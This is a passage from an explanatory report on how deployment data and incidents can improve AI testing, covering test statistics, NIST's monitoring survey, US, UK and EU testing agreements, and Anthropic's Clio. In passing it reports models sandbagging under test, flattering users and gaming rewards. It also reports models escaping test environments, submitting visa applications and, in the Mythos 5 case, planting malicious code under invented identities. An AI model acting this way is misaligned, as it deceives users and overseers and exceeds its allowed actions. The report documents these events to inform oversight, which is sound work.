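# How governments and companies use evidence from deployed AI systems to improve AI testing

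## Why tests before release miss what happens in use

A pre-release test measures an AI system's abilities, reliability or risks before the system goes into use. Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement made once the system is at least partly in use. Companies rely largely on pre-release tests to decide whether to release a system, but many failures appear only later, when large numbers of people use it for their own purposes. Companies hold most of the evidence of these failures, while public bodies help set testing methods.

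The evidence discussed in this report is deployment data, which is all the information that a system in use produces. It includes usage records, measured effects on people, and incident reports. Usage records are logs of what users asked and what the system answered or did, or summaries of those logs. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit set for it, though the exact definition varies between laws and guidelines. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

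A test needs inputs, a system that responds to them, and a grader, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether each response passes. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs that many testers share. Developers combine several kinds of test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company ran on updates to ChatGPT: fixed question sets in subjects such as mathematics and coding, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations, red teaming (in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave), and A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. A/B tests are a borderline case of testing before release, because some of the public is already using the new version.

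An AI system's test results may not hold in real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives three conditions for inferring how a system will behave in use from how it did on a test. The test must include enough trials to separate a real difference from noise, its inputs must resemble those of actual use, and a pass must reflect a lasting property of the system rather than familiarity with the test.

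### Varied inputs

Most benchmarks for generative AI consist of single, unconnected questions, as Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) note in *Reality Check*. Real users ramble, leave things out, change their minds and ask follow-up questions. Medical evaluations reflect little of this, according to *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026). Such tests lack representativeness, which is how closely the cases in a test match the full range of real use in kind and proportion.

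Developers often deliberately test models on unrepresentative prompts, choosing ones that are difficult or that tripped up earlier models, because hard prompts expose weaknesses faster. These tests help show what a model might do under pressure, but they are poor at showing how often it will do it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured the difference at OpenAI. They looked at kinds of forbidden content whose frequency in ChatGPT had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Scores on the company's hard prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance. When the researchers instead had the new model write the next reply in a random sample of recent real conversations, they predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases. The comparison covers only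 one company's models and excludes its business customers and coding product, but it checks test results directly against later use.

An agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering) may also fail because of a small change in wording. For example, it may handle a customer's request to "cancel my subscription" but not the same request worded as "end my plan". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts this inconsistency as a fault and tests for it by rewording each task and running it again.

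### Outputs that differ between runs

A language model normally chooses each piece of text at random from a list of likely continuations, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, under 20 settings of this random process. A single response matched the majority verdict for its prompt 92.5% of the time, so a tester who asked once would misjudge about 7.5% of prompts. Using three responses per prompt raised the agreement to 95%. These figures cover only this model, and a larger model graded the responses.

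*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes the share of runs that succeed from the share of tasks that an agent completes on every run. The second share can be much lower, because an agent that completes a task in 90% of independent runs has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing it ten times in a row.

Two agents with the same average score can differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose both score 80%. One always fails the same 20 tasks out of 100, so a deployer can learn not to give it those tasks. The other fails each task one time in five, so a deployer can't predict which attempts will fail. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. They applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models on two benchmarks, and found that reliability had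 improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy rose. Their sample predates the models of autumn 2026.

### Surrounding software and people

People use AI models through products, which add standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), tools, stored context and servers. Any of these can change while the model stays the same. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline to three changes to the product. One was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its choices. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several layers of software tests and use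 by Anthropic's own staff, partly because the bug affected only sessions that had been idle that long. Another change told the model to keep its text short. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and a 3% drop on one evaluation appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set after the complaints.

Tests before release can also miss problems caused by the servers that run a model. In August 2025, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong machines, and a routine change later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company's evaluations did not detect the decline users described, in part because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. With a second bug from the same weeks, a prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

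Tests can mispredict how a model will behave in use even when their inputs are realistic. Williams and colleagues used real conversations to forecast that GPT-5.4 would engage in a form of reward gaming they call calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations. The rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live one, such as tools that behave differently. They estimate that their worst error would have been about 2.5-fold if the test environment had matched the live one perfectly.

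How people use a model is even harder to reproduce in a test. A doctor may treat a model's output as a draft or as one piece of evidence among many, so *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) recommends studying the output's effect on the decision as well as the output itself. Most alignment benchmarks don't measure that effect. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) audited ten of them and found that their evidence was mostly about single responses, with little on the interaction between user and system or on the setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. It also notes that some models underperform when they are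 being tested.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. The update had done well on fixed tests, and users in a small A/B test had liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for this behaviour, known as sycophancy, and went ahead. It finished the release on a Friday and began a full rollback the following Monday. The A/B test did not reveal the problem because the users' approval was a result of the sycophancy.

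### Rare failures

A test can have perfect inputs and a perfect copy of the product and still miss a failure that seldom happens. The arithmetic is short. If a system fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

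*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use the rule of three to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. If an AI system passes all 10,000 of its tests, the rule puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 30,000 failures a day.

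| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95%) | Failures a day still possible at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero, but lower rates can still be dangerous. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of being missed in 10,000 trials. With 100 million conversations a day, a figure used here only for illustration, it would occur about 1,000 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical test set at hundreds to thousands of queries and the use of deployed models at billions of queries a day. Turning a count of failures into a rate requires knowing the exposure, which is the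 amount of use in which the failure could have occurred.

The calculation also overstates how much the test can show, because it assumes that the grader catches every failure, that the inputs resemble those in real use, and that the trials are independent. Rewordings of the same question are not independent, so 10,000 rewordings of 100 questions provide far less information than 10,000 separate questions.

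Testing before release is still useful, and Kaur argues against those who call it worthless. If a failure occurs in 1% of cases, 299 trials without a failure are enough to rule out that rate at the usual 95% standard. Rarer failures are harder to test for. If a tester initially thinks a harm is equally likely to occur once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, then after 520 prompts without a failure, the tester should still give the higher rate a probability of about 44%. For rare harms, Kaur recommends tests that better distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, rather than longer tests. In an example with invented rates, a red-teaming method breaks 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. One failed attack by that method would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary benchmark.

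Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a bad answer for each test query, then extrapolate how high the worst of those probabilities will climb as the number of queries grows. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which only someone who has seen the real queries can check.

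### What practitioners report about monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has surveyed the obstacles to monitoring AI systems in use. In April and May 2025, its testing centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, held three online workshops: one for 33 specialists from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 participants from a consortium that NIST runs. The staff put the number of outside experts at about 200. They also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4, presents the results and divides monitoring into six categories.

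| Category | Question | An obstacle that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable reference answers to check outputs against |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Little insight into who the users are and what they intend |
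| Security | Can attackers exploit or misuse it? | Deceptive behaviour that is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm spread thinly over thousands of people, which single incident reports miss |

Other difficulties run across all six categories, and Rao and colleagues put them into five groups:

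- Trusted methods and tools: practitioners lack accepted guidelines, and what works for one use may not suit another.
- Visibility and transparency: outsiders cannot see into models, and the exchange of information between organisations is immature. Participants did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.
- Pace of change: new versions arrive faster than human reviewers can follow.
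- Incentives and culture: competition rewards speed, and companies have little reason to publish unflattering facts.
- Resources: monitoring costs money and computing power, and qualified staff are scarce.

The document records practitioners' views and does not measure how common any of the problems are. Its counts of remarks depend on who attended the workshop and which papers the reviewers chose. For example, human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest this could mean researchers have neglected human factors, which is plausible but unproven.

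### Who holds which evidence

A developer, the organisation that builds an AI model, knows how it trained the model and what its own tests showed, and it holds the usage records of its own products. It often knows little about products that other companies build on the model unless those companies monitor use and report back. Its engineers also cannot read everything that passes through its servers. For example, Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search for its 2025 bugs by restricting access to the conversations in which the bugs had appeared.

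A deployer is an organisation that puts a model, or an application built on it, into use. A deployer such as a hospital or a bank knows the task, the users and the consequences of a mistake, but it tends to lack a view of the model's inner workings and the means to test it. Of 27 AI product companies that answered a survey for *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products, and 25.9% had no explicit criteria for evaluation. In 70.4% of them, programmers did the testing as a side task. The sample is small, but these companies build AI products, and an ordinary hospital is unlikely to be better equipped.

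Public testing bodies are government institutes that test AI systems or develop test methods, such as CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute. They have no product to sell and can examine competing companies' systems by the same method. But they also have no customers, so they have no continuous supply of usage records. They rely on what companies or the public choose to send them and what the law requires companies to hand over. One participant in the NIST workshops said that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events".

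Standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), bring companies, governments and researchers together to agree on technical standards, which are written methods or requirements that different testers can apply in the same way. These organisations don't run AI systems, so they depend on their members for evidence. They also work slowly relative to the pace of AI development. Rao and colleagues quote other researchers' warning that standards written today are unlikely to be enough in a year.

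### The learning cycle

No single organisation has all the evidence about a failure in use, so the failure improves later tests only if organisations share what they have. The full process has six steps.

1. **Collect.** A developer or deployer records what went wrong, together with the exposure.
2. **Share.** It passes the evidence, or a summary, to others who can use it.
3. **Diagnose.** Investigators work out whether the fault lay in the model, in the software around it or in the way people used it.
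4. **Build a test.** They write inputs and a grader that expose the same fault before release.
5. **Agree a standard.** Standards organisations or public bodies write the method down, so that results from different testers are comparable.
6. **Check it against later use.** After the next release, someone compares what the test predicted with what happened, and repairs or drops a test that predicted badly.

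Companies already complete parts of this route themselves. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI gathered users' reactions, provisionally traced the fault to a combination of training changes, and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Williams and colleagues carried out the last step when they finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at measurements from real use, and the comparison revealed the 21-fold error. Both efforts relied on data that OpenAI already held, whereas a hospital with a failure it can't explain, or a public institute with a promising test, has to get the missing evidence from someone else.

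## Public bodies, companies and the agreements between them

Public testing bodies in the US and the UK have no general legal right to examine a company's AI models. They work by agreement, and each company chooses what to show them. The European Union has given its regulator a right to demand access.

### CAISSI's agreements with developers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 it signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, and would work with the company on research into measuring and reducing models' risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest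 safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that such memoranda are not legally binding.

Later that year the US and UK institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December. They published a technical report and a shorter summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought its announced partners to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. The centre had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the administration's AI policy, and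 a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them "ongoing". Meta was not among the five partners, but the White House was pressing it to join in June, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

The centre took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

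NIST's two announcements cover models more fully than they cover evidence from use:

| Subject | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models before release | Access to major new models | Evaluation before the public can use them, in classified settings if necessary |
| Models after release | Access continues | Assessment after deployment |
| Safeguards | Joint research on reducing risks | Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed |
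| Deployment data | No mention | No mention, apart from a general reference to information-sharing |

A tester with access to a released model can send it prompts and may well find a fault, but can't learn how often real users meet that fault unless the company supplies usage records or a summary of them. The 2026 announcement refers generally to information-sharing, which might cover such records, but it is mostly about national security. Evaluators from several agencies can take part and give feedback through a task force that CAISSI convenes. This arrangement suits questions such as whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, but is less suited to finding out how often a chatbot gives patients bad advice.

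### The joint work of 2025

The most detailed public accounts of what these agreements led to are two posts from 12 September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

That July, CAISI worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI's staff early access so they could learn the system's design, and the staff attacked the product once it was public. They found two new security flaws that, under certain conditions, would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could access during a session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then built an attack that worked about half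 the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

From May 2025, the UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their usual restrictions, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections, including its system for banning accounts, so that the testers could examine the safeguards separately. The two teams met about once a week through the releases of both products.

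The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by further training its classifiers (models that sort content into allowed and forbidden). It also turned a set of attacks that the institute had found against OpenAI's monitoring system into a repeatable test for later versions, although these attacks came from experts and not from ordinary use.

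Anthropic gave both institutes access to its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers to stop attempts to obtain dangerous material. The government testers received several early versions of the filters, along with models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. They could see the filters' scores in real time, and they had documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. At critical times the teams were in contact every day.

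The testers found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some individually. One attack revealed a weakness that a patch would not have fixed, so the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using another attack, which the testers had produced with an automated system, to guide changes.

The institutes have published much less about this work. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards, and refers readers to the companies for the rest. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does much the same. Nearly all the detail therefore comes from the companies, which had reason to present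 the work as a success. However, they also reported some embarrassing findings, such as an attack on a released product that worked half the time, which makes their accounts more credible.

Neither company published failure rates from before and after the changes, so a reader can't tell how much safer the products became. OpenAI reports the UK institute's view that the whole moderation system was substantially stronger by the end. Successful attacks then required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. This is useful evidence of how hard the system is to break, but it doesn't show how often anyone tried or whether misuse fell. The testers also had help that a real attacker would lack, as OpenAI points out, so their success rate can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

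Another partnership did use evidence from real conversations. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, on a classifier to detect nuclear misuse. The agency contributed expertise that Anthropic lacked. Anthropic ran the classifier on Claude's traffic and checked it against records it already held. It reported that early deployment data suggested the classifier worked well with real conversations, but gave no error rate with that statement. Anthropic planned to share the method with other developers.

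### How the bodies differ

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department. It has no statutory power to examine a model and, like CAISSI, depends on developers' consent, but it has far more money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reports that CAISSI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the UK institute.

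The British government narrowed the institute's mandate in February 2025, when it changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, told Fortune (2025) that this could leave a range of harms unaddressed, including discrimination and loss of privacy. A narrower mandate lets specialists concentrate on severe dangers such as biological misuse, where the institute has done some of its best-documented work. But many everyday failures of deployed systems are unrelated to security, and the institute now has less reason to ask companies for evidence of them.

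The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that the American and British institutes lack. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model when a company's documents don't show whether the company complies with the Act, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers, so there has been little time to see how well they work.

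Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Members can compare methods and run tests together, but the network can't compel developers to do anything, and its members rely on whatever access to AI systems they have in their own countries. Singapore, a member, also runs its own programme for testing applications already in use.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* lists among its aims safety research, agreed good practice and sharing information with lawmakers, academics and civil society. The forum's members hold the usage records that the public bodies lack. But the forum can't serve as an independent check on its members, because they fund it and decide what to tell it.

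| Body | Power over developers | Funding | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | None; agreements are not binding | About $10 million a year | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Roughly $80 million a year | Models, prototypes of safeguards and internal documents, if the developer agrees |
| EU AI Office | Can require access and fine those who refuse | EU budget | Models and, if necessary, source code |
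| International network | None | Members pay for their own work | Whatever members can obtain |
| Frontier Model Forum | None | Member companies | Whatever members choose to share |

### New arrangements in Washington

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route, run by national security agencies, for the US government to examine models. The order followed the development of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the agencies are to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If a model scores above a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the first "trusted partners" receive it. The government helps to select these partners, such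 as operators of critical infrastructure, for early access. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the testing framework. It did not disclose the document, the measurements or the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The leading developers were due to see a draft at a meeting with the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

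Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published set of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. The Federation of American Scientists objects specifically that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests independently. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from developers, though involving them would take extra time. The proposal would improve the tests but keep them secret, so other testers and standards organisations still couldn't use them.

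The government can also influence releases without using the testing scheme. SiliconANGLE reports that the administration put export controls on Fable, the public version of Mythos, and told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. A developer deciding whether to join a voluntary programme has reason to consider what else the government might do.

Incidents in companies' own tests added to the pressure for firmer rules. During the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models under evaluation had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter on the incidents at Meta called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose what happens in evaluations.

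Trump chose another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
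3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISSI, did not sign. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding and the text leaves room for later laws. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

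The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had created in October. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

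The first layer of the Accord covers deployment, so companies that keep their commitments will gather evidence from systems in use. But the auditors report to the company's board, and their findings do not go to CAISSI or the public under any of the four layers. The administration has not said how it will check that companies comply. It has separately told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), that instruction followed an episode in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications.

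OpenAI has asked for federal legislation that would have the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced AI systems through a stronger CAISI. It wants this testing to be part of a single national framework that draws on existing state laws.

### Voluntary and compulsory access

A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement at any time. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A year earlier, Anthropic had praised its work with the institute. Neither side has said the relationship is over, and the British government said the two continue to collaborate.

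The reason for the refusal is not clear. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but the UK institute had tested Mythos 5 despite similar limits. The institute had also recently reported awkward results from cyber tests, in which it recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off Anthropic's cyber safeguards, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary use.

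Ticong reports that Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and the model's behaviour, paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment. The company may have held back Mythos 5.1 because it was cautious about such tests or because it disliked the attention. Either way, the institute lost its chance to influence the safeguards before release and had no legal power to insist on one.

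Voluntary access has strengths. In 2025 the companies built special test versions, explained their designs and stayed in constant contact with the testers. A law can require a company to hand over a model or a document, but it is much harder to make engineers help, and testers who don't know a system may not know what to ask for. The companies also had reasons to cooperate, because skilled testers attacked their products and they could repair the flaws before criminals found them.

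Those reasons weaken when the likely findings are embarrassing or when a test would delay a release. With compulsory access, every large developer would have to take part, and a public body could test competing models under the same conditions. The testers could also publish an unwelcome result without risking their access to the next model. A testing body that depends on developers' goodwill has an incentive to soften its findings. There is no public evidence that either institute has done so, but it would be hard for an outsider to detect.

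Public bodies need money as well as legal power to examine AI models. On $10 million a year, CAISSI could not examine every major model closely, whatever rights Congress gave it. Compulsory access also means that more people handle dangerous models and private information, and the British tests of Mythos 5 showed that an evaluation can reach external systems. A government could station evaluators inside a company to avoid some of the trouble of moving models and records. The evaluators might come to share the views of the company's staff, so they would need secure jobs and a manager outside the company.

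The best case is for combining a legal minimum that no developer can refuse with closer voluntary work. The 2025 collaborations show what willing companies can provide, but the Mythos 5.1 decision shows why the minimum is necessary. The European powers are so new that no one has yet shown that compelled access finds more faults. To help much with the study of failures in use, a legal minimum would have to cover summaries of usage records and exposure figures as well as models. The published American terms don't mention those summaries or figures.

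### CAISSI's money and independence

CAISSI is in a weak position to take on a larger role. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in an article carried by ABC News, that the centre had no permanent leader and a record of departures. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also its acting director. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had suddenly stopped.

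Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a story from the news site The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information also reported that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited both men to co-manage the centre.

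Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The Straits Times reports that in 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies gave some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports President Trump. These donations are not evidence that anyone has changed a CAISSI finding, but outsiders can't check because the centre no longer publishes its reports.

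Bringing the centre closer to the president could also have benefits. CAISI is small and easy to ignore, and a direct line to the White House could bring it influence and perhaps a larger budget. Companies may take its requests more seriously if they believe the president's staff support those requests. Its findings could also reach the people who decide on export controls and release dates before they make those decisions. These benefits are plausible but have not yet appeared, while the centre has already stopped publishing.

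A testing body can be part of a government and still publish unwelcome findings. The UK institute, which belongs to a ministry, reported the misbehaviour of Mythos 5. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, also a government body, crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets safety standards. CAISI could move closer to the White House and still protect its work if it had a permanent director, a fixed rule on when to publish and outside experts who could check its classified results. If it doesn't publish its results, other testers can't repeat its measurements, and a hospital or bank choosing an AI system can't learn from them.

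## What usage records show and how companies share them

The published agreements between American officials and AI developers don't mention usage records, so outsiders learn how people use AI systems mainly from summaries that companies choose to release. These summaries describe fairly well what people use AI models for, but contain much less about how often the models fail or what happens to users afterwards.

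### Three kinds of deployment data

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, made an early case for governments to collect deployment data themselves. They distinguish three kinds:

- Integration data shows which applications and industries use a model, and how much. The company that runs the model on its servers usually holds it.
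- Application data shows what people do inside a product, such as asking it to screen CVs. The product's developer usually holds it.
- Impact data covers incidents and wider effects, such as changes in employment. Much of it comes from observing people and institutions outside the product.

Stein and colleagues want governments to link all three. Usage data might show that many employers screen applicants with the same few AI systems, so a bias in one system could affect applicants at every company that uses it. To find out whether it did, someone would also need to know whom the employers rejected.

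Linking the data is harder when several companies are involved. For example, when Duolingo builds a language-learning product on an OpenAI model, Duolingo receives the usage records. OpenAI's servers also process them, but OpenAI's customers expect privacy. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, can run on a user's own computer, where no central company sees what happens. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues that incident reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a model, not only its developer.

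Stein and colleagues list nine data points that governments could start requesting. Companies and researchers now publish some of them, though often only as percentages.

| Data point | Possible use | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of use | Measuring how fast AI use grows | User totals for some products |
| Use by industry | Finding critical sectors that rely heavily on one model | Shares by task or occupation, which don't match industries exactly |
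| Use by location | Comparing AI use with regional economic results | Shares for some products |
| Time when the model is unavailable | Reducing harm from outages | Companies' status pages |
| Purpose of requests | Deciding which uses regulators should examine first | Shares of conversations for some products |
| Use of tools, such as web browsers | Judging how far systems can act alone | Partial estimates |
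| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Studying sycophancy, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Research collections such as WildChat, with about a million conversations |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measuring misuse and how well safeguards work | Selected cases that companies describe |
| Incidents | Preventing repeated failures | Databases that draw largely on news reports |

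Stein and colleagues also point out drawbacks. Figures on use by industry could reveal gaps in the market to competitors. A duty to report misuse could give companies a reason to detect less of it. Users who agree to share their chats may also differ from those who don't.

### How Clio summarises conversations

The best-documented way of turning private conversations into publishable data is Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study the use of its Claude models. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, AI models do the reading, and most analysts see only descriptions of large groups of conversations. The process has eight steps:

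1. Draw a sample. For its main study, Anthropic took a million conversations at random from free and Pro users of Claude.ai between 17 and 24 October 2024. It left out business customers.
2. Extract features. A small model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to omit names, places and other identifying details. Ordinary software works out simpler features, such as the number of turns.
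3. Convert the summaries into numbers. Another model turns each short summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. Form clusters. An algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into *k* groups.
5. Drop small clusters. Each cluster must contain a minimum number of conversations and a minimum number of separate accounts, so one very active user can't form a cluster alone.
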